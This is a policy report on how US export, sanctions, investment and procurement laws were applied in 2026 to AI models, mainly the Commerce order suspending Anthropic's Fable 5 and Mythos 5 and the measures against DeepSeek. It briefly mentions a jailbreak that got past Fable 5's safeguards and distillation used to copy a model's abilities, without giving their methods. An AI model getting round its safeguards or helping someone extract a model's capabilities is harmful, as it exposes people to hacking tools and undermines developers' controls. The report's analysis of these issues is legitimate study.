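# Using Existing Trade and Security Laws to Govern AI Models in the United States

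## The laws in question and why they are applied to AI

The United States has no federal statute written to control artificial intelligence models. The government has turned to laws that Congress passed for other purposes: to stop sensitive goods from leaving the country, freeze the assets of hostile states, review foreign takeovers, keep Chinese equipment out of telephone networks, force the sale of TikTok, and protect federal computers from untrustworthy suppliers. In 2026, officials used or threatened to use several of these laws against Chinese AI companies and one American developer, Anthropic. Lawyers, companies, and officials disagree about whether the laws permit these uses and whether they should.

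Each law applies to a particular act, such as an export or a purchase, and most also require a foreign party. Much of the argument therefore depends on what is transferred when somebody uses a model, and from whom to whom.

### Weights, access and copying

The models at issue are programs that produce text, code or images on request. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusting the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, according to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the network's design together make up the whole working model.

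Most users never receive a model's weights. They use an app or a website, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. This is remote access, a term that also covers renting computer chips in a distant data centre. A developer that hosts its model can log or filter requests, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone within hours of a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from them.

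Other developers publish the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* uses it to define an open-weight model as one whose learned parameters anyone may download, modify and run. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can recall the files once they are published, and a user can get around the built-in safeguards with further training. The developer also can't see how people use the model. This benefits users, because an American company can run a copy on its own machine without sending its requests to the developer. Open models are also not far behind the best models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading ones four to seven months behind, depending on the measure, according to Lawfare.

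Distillation blurs the line between remote access to a model and possession of its weights. Someone with only remote access sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but it can reproduce abilities that the first developer spent heavily to create, without access to the original weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of extracting capabilities from its models this way. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors who do so, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

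The legal term "foreign adversary" recurs throughout. It means a country that a particular law or regulation names as one, in practice chiefly China and Russia. The lists differ slightly. The 2024 law aimed at TikTok covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules have also named Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

### Who acts, and on what authority

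A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The Constitution gives the President some authority directly, but not a general power to license private companies' products. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. In an executive order, the President instructs federal officials how to use powers they already have. The order can place a duty on a company only if a law authorizes that duty.

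Executive orders usually name the law they rely on in their opening clause. One published in the Federal Register (2025) cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act and a provision of immigration law. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up voluntary government review of the most advanced models, cites no specific statute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invokes only the Constitution and the laws in general. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a compulsory version would have needed an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked it without one.

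Citing a statute is not enough if its words do not cover the action. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that expressly authorises duties.

Several parts of the government hold pieces of this authority:

- The President declares the emergencies that unlock IEEPA and can block a foreign investment.
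- The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and can also prohibit technology transactions tied to a foreign adversary. It houses the government's AI testing centre too, whose staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).
- The Treasury administers most economic sanctions and chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).
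- Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to remove a supplier's products. The Pentagon can do the same for military systems, and has a separate power to exclude suppliers from sensitive contracts.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, decides which radio and network devices may go on sale.

Officials can have influence outside their formal responsibilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Amazon contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with its safety concerns about Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

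Congress could replace this arrangement with a licensing law for AI models, but as of early December 2026 it had not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. In the meantime, the White House and the leading developers have a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the participants as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have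 until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Officials use older laws mainly because of that gap, but also because the laws are broadly worded and several let an agency act without the public notice and comment that ordinary rules require. BIS, for example, can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect.

### The laws

The table lists the eight legal tools in order of age. Each year is that of the main enactment, and later amendments widened several of the tools.

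| Law | Year | Original target | Act it regulates | Agency in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 1977 | Hostile foreign states and their assets, after the President declares an emergency | Transaction in which a foreign party has an interest, including imports and exports | President; Treasury for most sanctions |
| Foreign investment review (Defense Production Act, section 721) | 1988, widened 2018 | Foreign takeovers of companies important to defence | Investment | CFIUS, chaired by Treasury; President decides on blocking a deal |
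| Pentagon supply-chain authority (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2011 | Sabotage or spying through suppliers of military computer systems | Federal purchase | Pentagon |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), carried out by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | 2018 | Civilian goods and know-how with military uses | Export | BIS, in Commerce |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | 2018 | Risky technology suppliers to the government | Federal purchase, and continued use on federal systems | Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, each for its own share of agencies |
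| Information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule, issued under IEEPA | 2019 order, 2021 rule | Chinese telecoms equipment | Import or other transaction tied to a foreign adversary | Commerce |
| Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the basis of the FCC's Covered List | 2020 | Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks | Device sale, and purchases with federal subsidies | FCC |
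| Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the app law) | 2024 | TikTok | App distribution and hosting | Justice Department enforces; President can designate further apps |

None of the eight laws applies to a model because of how capable or dangerous it is. An official worried about a model has to find an export, a transaction or a purchase to act on, and which law the official can use depends on how the model reaches its users. An American company serving American citizens from American servers falls outside nearly all of these laws unless it sells to the government.

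### Three test cases

Two of the cases involve DeepSeek, whose release of a language model in January 2025 rattled American stock markets. The company offers its models both as a hosted service and as published weights.

The first case is a hosted chatbot, such as DeepSeek's app. When someone in Ohio types a question into the app, the question goes to computers that the Chinese company controls. DeepSeek can keep the question, shape the answer and change the model at any time. This arrangement involves a foreign company, a continuing service, a flow of American data abroad and an app that Apple and Google distribute, so almost every law in the table aimed at foreign technology has some basis to apply.

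If an American company downloads DeepSeek's open weights and runs them on a server in Virginia, users' questions stay in the country and DeepSeek need not know that the copy exists. The weights may still be the same as the chatbot's. The foreign link is the model's origin and any habits or flaws left by its training. The US government has not decided what to do about such copies. Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", Lawfare reports, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A July 2026 Homeland Security order covered some copies by telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products built on its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from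 their systems* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to private computers or personal use.

The remaining case concerns foreign access to American AI, rather than foreign technology entering the United States. An American developer, such as Anthropic, keeps its weights secret and sells access through an interface to customers in many countries. The government worries about what a foreign customer might learn from the model's answers or do with them. Export control is the obvious law to apply, but the weights have not left the developer, so it is unclear what the developer has exported.

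### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- May 15, 2019: President Trump signs Executive Order 13873, declaring an emergency over foreign adversaries' communications technology.
- March 12, 2020: The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act becomes law.
- January 19, 2021: The Commerce Department publishes its first ICTS rule.
- March 12, 2021: The FCC publishes its first Covered List.
- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
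- April 24, 2024: President Biden signs the app law.
- June 20, 2024: The Commerce Department uses the ICTS rule to ban sales of Kaspersky antivirus software.
- January 13, 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which controls exports of some closed model weights and exempts published ones.
- January 17, 2025: The Supreme Court upholds the app law.
- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model with open weights.
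- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: The House passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access.
- February 20, 2026: The Supreme Court rules that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.
- Early 2026: The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review of advanced models.
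- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 23, 2026: Legion Legaltech challenges the Anthropic order in federal court in Washington.
- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.
- July 16, 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 with open weights.
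- July 24, 2026: Homeland Security orders civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them.
- October 20, 2026: The Federal Register publishes the DeepSeek order.
- December 3, 2026: The White House task force and AI companies set the first deadlines under their nonbinding accord, as reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

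## Four views on using existing law

People disagree about whether the government should be able to stop an AI model, and whether laws about exports, telecoms equipment and federal purchasing are an acceptable way to do it. Trump administration officials answer yes to both. Republican chairmen of several House committees want the Commerce Department to use the same laws against Chinese products. Anthropic and a number of lawyers and advocacy groups agree that the government needs a power to block dangerous releases, but want Congress to pass a new law granting it. Analysts at several free-market think tanks oppose requiring government permission under any law. Some people combine parts of two positions.

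### Use the laws now

Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on June 9, 2026. Within days, AI experts at Amazon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Officials believed it gave ordinary users the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a limited group with access to Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on June 12. The main argument for using older laws is that officials can apply them as soon as a threat appears, while Congress could not have passed a new law in three days.

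David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest defence a day later in a post on X, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. By his account, the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the control and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

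Supporters also rely on evidence that the public can't see. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre makes such assessments. The news site Semafor reported a further motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If officials have such intelligence, they have good reason not to publish it, but then nobody outside the government can check their judgment. Anthropic says the White House never mentioned Chinese access when it raised the jailbreak.

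Supporters argue that Congress deliberately gave officials wide discretion. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Dilyn Loveless (2026) summarizes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as advanced AI models. Kessler also defended the procedure for is-informed letters, the private notices that tell a single company it now needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their sign-off to send a letter. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now know this. He also expects the government to write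 more rules on model releases, so he does not treat letters as a permanent substitute.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after BIS reassessed the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. The withdrawal, eighteen days into the order, supports the claim that officials can lift such a control almost as easily as they impose it, although they alone chose the timing.

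Lawyers who advise companies on technology rules see the same preference for quick tools at the FCC. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, give four reasons why the administration has come to favour the Covered List over the Commerce Department's ICTS rule:

- Breadth: most devices that emit radio energy need FCC authorisation before sale, and that takes in products with digital circuits or power supplies as well as phones and routers.
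- Speed: once a national security body finds a product unacceptable, the FCC does not re-examine the finding, and it usually updates the list on the next business day.
- Flexibility: officials can word an entry broadly and then exempt trusted products one at a time.
- Resilience: an FCC bureau makes the listing, and the agency has argued in court that a company must first appeal to the full commission before any judge hears the case.

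Goel and colleagues explain the mechanism to clients without recommending it, and a company on the list would consider the last of these a defect. They note that both parties built it, since Trump signed the Secure Networks Act and Biden signed the Secure Equipment Act. The Covered List is of limited use for AI, however, because the FCC authorises devices and a model is software.

### Aim them at foreign adversaries

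Several House Republicans want the Commerce Department to use its powers more aggressively, but against China. In October 2025, Moolenaar, Mast and colleagues (2025), five committee and subcommittee chairmen, wrote to Lutnick to ask that the office that runs the ICTS rule investigate adversary products in critical and emerging industries, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Republicans Ask Commerce Department to Investigate CCP-Tied Tech Threats* (2025). At the July 2026 hearing, one of the signers, Bill Huizenga, asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on sectors they had named, such as chipmaking equipment and subsea cables. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. In the same nine months, the bureau had cut off foreign access to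 an American company's two newest models.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, has made the most detailed case on AI. In a letter of January 28, 2026, he asked the ICTS office to "immediately propose sectoral rulemaking" on models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His central point is about control, since Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence. He also wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' data back to China and shapes its answers to fit Communist Party censorship. Americans who use the hosted chatbot have no protection against either practice.

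Moolenaar also argued that the danger remains when Americans run the weights on their own computers. He cited a November 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike, whose researchers downloaded DeepSeek's R1, ran it on their own computer and asked it to write code. When a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the likelihood of severe security flaws in the code rose by up to 50 percent. If the result holds, a Chinese model can be a security problem even when it runs with no connection to China. But CrowdStrike could not determine the cause, so the test does not show that anyone planted the flaws. Moolenaar's letter also gives no baseline rate, so a reader can't tell how many more flawed programs a 50 percent rise means.

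In April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation into two American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on open weights from Moonshot AI. Estimates in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) put Chinese models' share of AI use worldwide at about 1 percent in late 2024 and about 30 percent a year later. Moolenaar warned that Chinese developers could give Beijing the data they collect from the two companies. That worry is sound for a hosted service, but not for downloaded weights that a company runs on its own servers.

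This reasoning does not justify controlling American models. Beijing cannot order Anthropic to hand over its customers' data, and American courts, regulators and congressional committees can question the company. The ICTS rule, the Covered List and the app law already reflect this distinction between foreign and American companies, since all three require some foreign tie.

The line between American and foreign products is not always clear. Composer 2 is an American company's product that contains Chinese weights. The Fable order concerned an American model, but officials cited the foreigners who might use it as the reason. Moolenaar doesn't rely on existing law alone, and in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), he promised to keep working for legislation to modernise export controls and limit China's access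 to American technology through distillation. Any such limit would have to work partly through the American companies that sell access to their models.

### Write a statute first

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the news outlet Transformer, described problems that many people who favour regulation saw in the order. The government apparently wanted Fable off the market for everyone, including Americans, but export law let it act only on foreigners. The order ended access for everyone because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Transformer accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected that the order followed no formal test or agreed threshold, came after customers had begun to rely on the model, and applied to a company the administration was already fighting.

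Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion through legal analysis three days after the order. He thinks the export rules give the government a plausible legal basis, though he doubts that a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an export. By contrast, he calls the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk legally dubious. He argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process".

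Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed much the same thing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted to regulate advanced models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter a model's release only if it posed unacceptable risks in those four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Amodei says he would not have supported this in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law might have imposed burdens while missing the real dangers. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed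 how much damage such systems could do to computer security.

In a companion document, Anthropic (2026) offered lawmakers several ways to limit this power. The law would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency in charge could act only on four listed violations:

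- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards running.

The agency might also have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a restriction at once, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

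That emergency provision answers part of the administration's argument about speed. Passing such a law would be slow, but under it an official could stop a model as fast as Lutnick did, and a judge would review the decision soon afterwards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 order that contrasts with the companion document's proposal. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, that officials supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. The companion document would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had published the proposal before it received the order.

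Developers disagree about how strong the new power should be. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, calls for an evaluator that cannot block releases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Advocacy groups worry more about who would hold the power. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects that the President can now decide in secret which models are released and who gets them early. The White House could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Whichever law officials invoke, Conner would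 let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but he would require disclosure, allow court challenges and possibly let Congress override the restriction.

Conner argues that the Anthropic order turned a voluntary review programme into a compulsory one. His main evidence is OpenAI's decision on June 26 to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. OpenAI said publicly that it did this at the government's request. Conner infers that it complied because it feared similar treatment, which is reasonable given that Anthropic had to shut down its models two weeks earlier.

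The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test and perhaps license models. It also points out that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the testing. New legal powers would not replace the lost expertise.

### No permission requirement from any source

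Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this case in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* on May 7, 2026, a month before the Anthropic order. Loesel (2026) argues that once a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, officials can ask for almost anything in return. The first condition may be proof that a model will not help build a cyberweapon. A later administration could ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

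Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. He says officials designed the system as a light check after release. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model matched what the government calls core socialist values, which turned registration into a licence. The example shows how such a system can grow, but China's courts rarely stop the government from dictating what a product may say. American evidence is more mixed. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon used a security law to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power.

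The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that any broad reading of an emergency law passes to the next president, including one the reading's present supporters will dislike. Cato does not discuss AI. Its example is a Democratic president who declares a climate emergency in 2029, links fossil fuels to foreign adversaries, and uses IEEPA to ban imports of petrol-driven cars. Cato therefore welcomes the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, as a limit on every future president. Because the argument applies only to stretching old statutes, people who want Congress to pass a clearly written AI law can use it too.

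Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the White House science office in 2025, compares the Anthropic affair to events in an imaginary country with no drug regulator. In *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026), the country's officials boast that they do not license medicines. Then a company sells a powerful new drug without using a voluntary review, some patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. In a few weeks, Ball writes, the country moves from a system too lax for the risk to one that experts find incomprehensibly strict. Ten days later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the result of the affair a de facto licensing regime. He thinks its great defect is that nobody knows what a company must do to get a licence, and he suspects the officials don't know either.

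Ball objects to government approval of individual models but has proposed other kinds of law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Later that year, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that statutes on advanced AI should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Ball therefore wants a statute, as Amodei does, but shares Loesel's objection to a licence. Sacks has also taken a mixed position. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he got Trump to delay the voluntary review order, then relented when the White House cut the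 review period from 90 days to 30. Weeks later he was defending a compulsory control on a single company.

Loesel's preferred substitute, voluntary testing, already exists. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release, and several other developers agreed to do the same in May 2026. The centre can warn a developer about a problem it finds, but voluntary testing gives no one the power to act if the developer disagrees. The administration says this is what happened with Fable.

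The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises a practical objection. It argues that export controls work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods that inspectors can trace by serial number. Software has no such serial numbers. Still, Anthropic's servers worked as a chokepoint on June 12. The objection is stronger for open weights, which nobody can switch off.

### Four questions that divide them

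The question of reach is whether a law's wording covers a model as people actually use it. Loveless can cite decades of controls on software and know-how, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the June order went further by applying to mere use of a model. A law that covers DeepSeek's app may not cover a copy of the company's model weights in Virginia.

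The views also differ on whether a company can learn the reasons for an order and get an independent official or judge to reverse it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. Kessler considers the letters ordinary procedure.

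A law fits a harm when it restricts the act that causes the harm. A ban on foreign users does not cover an American who misuses the same model, and a rule about data flowing to China does not cover flawed code written by a copy of a model that never connects to China.

The administration's best argument is that using existing law is faster than waiting for Congress, and its critics concede much of this. Amodei, for example, opens his essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. The two sides disagree about whether that delay justifies using laws Congress wrote for other purposes, and for how long.

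## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Officials were able to stop Fable 5 within three days of its release because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already let them impose a licence requirement by private letter. It is less clear whether the letter was lawful, because the regulations cover exports, and Anthropic's customers received answers from a model that stayed on servers Anthropic controlled.

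### How the regulations work

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the President regulates exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. The U.S. Code adds a power over certain activities of Americans, wherever they are. BIS carries out the statute through the EAR. An American company that wants to sell an AI chip overseas works through the regulations in roughly this order:

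1. The company checks that it has an "item". Items are goods, software and technology, and technology means information that somebody needs to develop, produce or use a good or a program. Published software and information generally fall outside the regulations.
2. It looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; an E in that position stands for technology.
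3. It checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
4. It asks who will use the item and for what. Part 744 of the EAR requires a licence for some uses, such as missiles and chemical weapons, even when the item appears on no list.
5. If any of these checks calls for a licence, the company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. For some uses the reviewers start from a presumption of denial.

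If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so a company can show the material to an engineer with a green card but may need a licence to show it to a colleague on a temporary visa.

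BIS can also skip the list by sending an is-informed letter. The letter usually names particular customers that may have a link to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and a public restriction often follows.

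### The control on model weights that BIS dropped

Until 2025, export controls affected AI almost entirely through chips. In the Biden administration's last week, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined a worldwide licensing system for chips with a new control on the weights of some closed models. The control applied to unpublished weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS classed these weights as technology, under the number 4E091. It also wrote a companion rule for weights produced abroad. Such rules extend American law to some foreign-made items because their makers relied on American technology.

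On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not remove the text, so companies were unsure about older requirements that the rule had moved. One of these, dating from November 2023, required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer's own offices were elsewhere. BIS received questions about whether this requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that it did.

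When the letter reached Anthropic twelve days later, the control list still contained an entry for closed model weights that BIS had said it would not enforce. Some commentators on the order, including Rozenshtein, treated the rule as already gone. The entry would have helped the government little anyway, because it covered copies of the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

### The order and its withdrawal

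A letter signed by Lutnick and dated June 12, 2026, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

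The public learned of the order from Anthropic. A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter's text did not become public until June 16, so the first lawyers to write about it had to guess its legal basis. Just Security correctly guessed ECRA but discussed the power over weapons of mass destruction, which Lutnick had not used.

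Negotiations began immediately. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met with Commerce officials and Cairncross in Washington.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which applied only to Mythos 5. It exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it could provide Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had used, remained under the order until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. S&P Global (2026) nevertheless describes the outcome as a partial reversal and does not explain which part of the order remained in force.

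### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials believed that the bypass gave the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's summary of public reporting describes these as the ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. In his letter, Lutnick also expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks presented the order as a last resort after Anthropic, by his account, refused to act.

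Anthropic considered the bypass narrow, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. The company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and none of them had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. Because it thought perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, it relied on making attacks narrow or expensive and on keeping customer data for 30 days to detect and investigate them. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new model releases. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

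Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between these accounts. The order's legality depends only partly on which is right. BIS has wide discretion to judge a risk unacceptable, but even a court that accepted its judgment about the bypass could find that the law did not permit this kind of ban. The more serious legal doubts concern the two provisions that Lutnick cited and the meaning of "export".

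### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick's first citation was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that deals with emerging and foundational technologies. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to control the export, reexport or in-country transfer of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required". That wording describes an is-informed letter almost exactly and is the best textual support for the order. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

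The difficulty is the phrase about subsection (a). Under that subsection, the President must run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies essential to national security. The officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". The law firm Akin Gump read the statute this way a month after it passed, writing in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that Congress had required an interagency, regular-order process for identifying these technologies.

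Kessler testified that the letter went through no interagency review. That testimony does not rule out an earlier finding about AI models, but Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay both analyse the letter in detail and mention no such finding.

The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if Commerce had to finish a public comment process first. A dangerous technology can appear suddenly, and Congress must have meant the Secretary to have some way to control it in the meantime. This is a reasonable account of the word "interim," but the sentence can also mean that the Secretary may send letters after identifying a technology and before publishing the full regulation. That reading fits the grammar better, because the letters and the regulations are both ways to control technology that has already gone through subsection (a).

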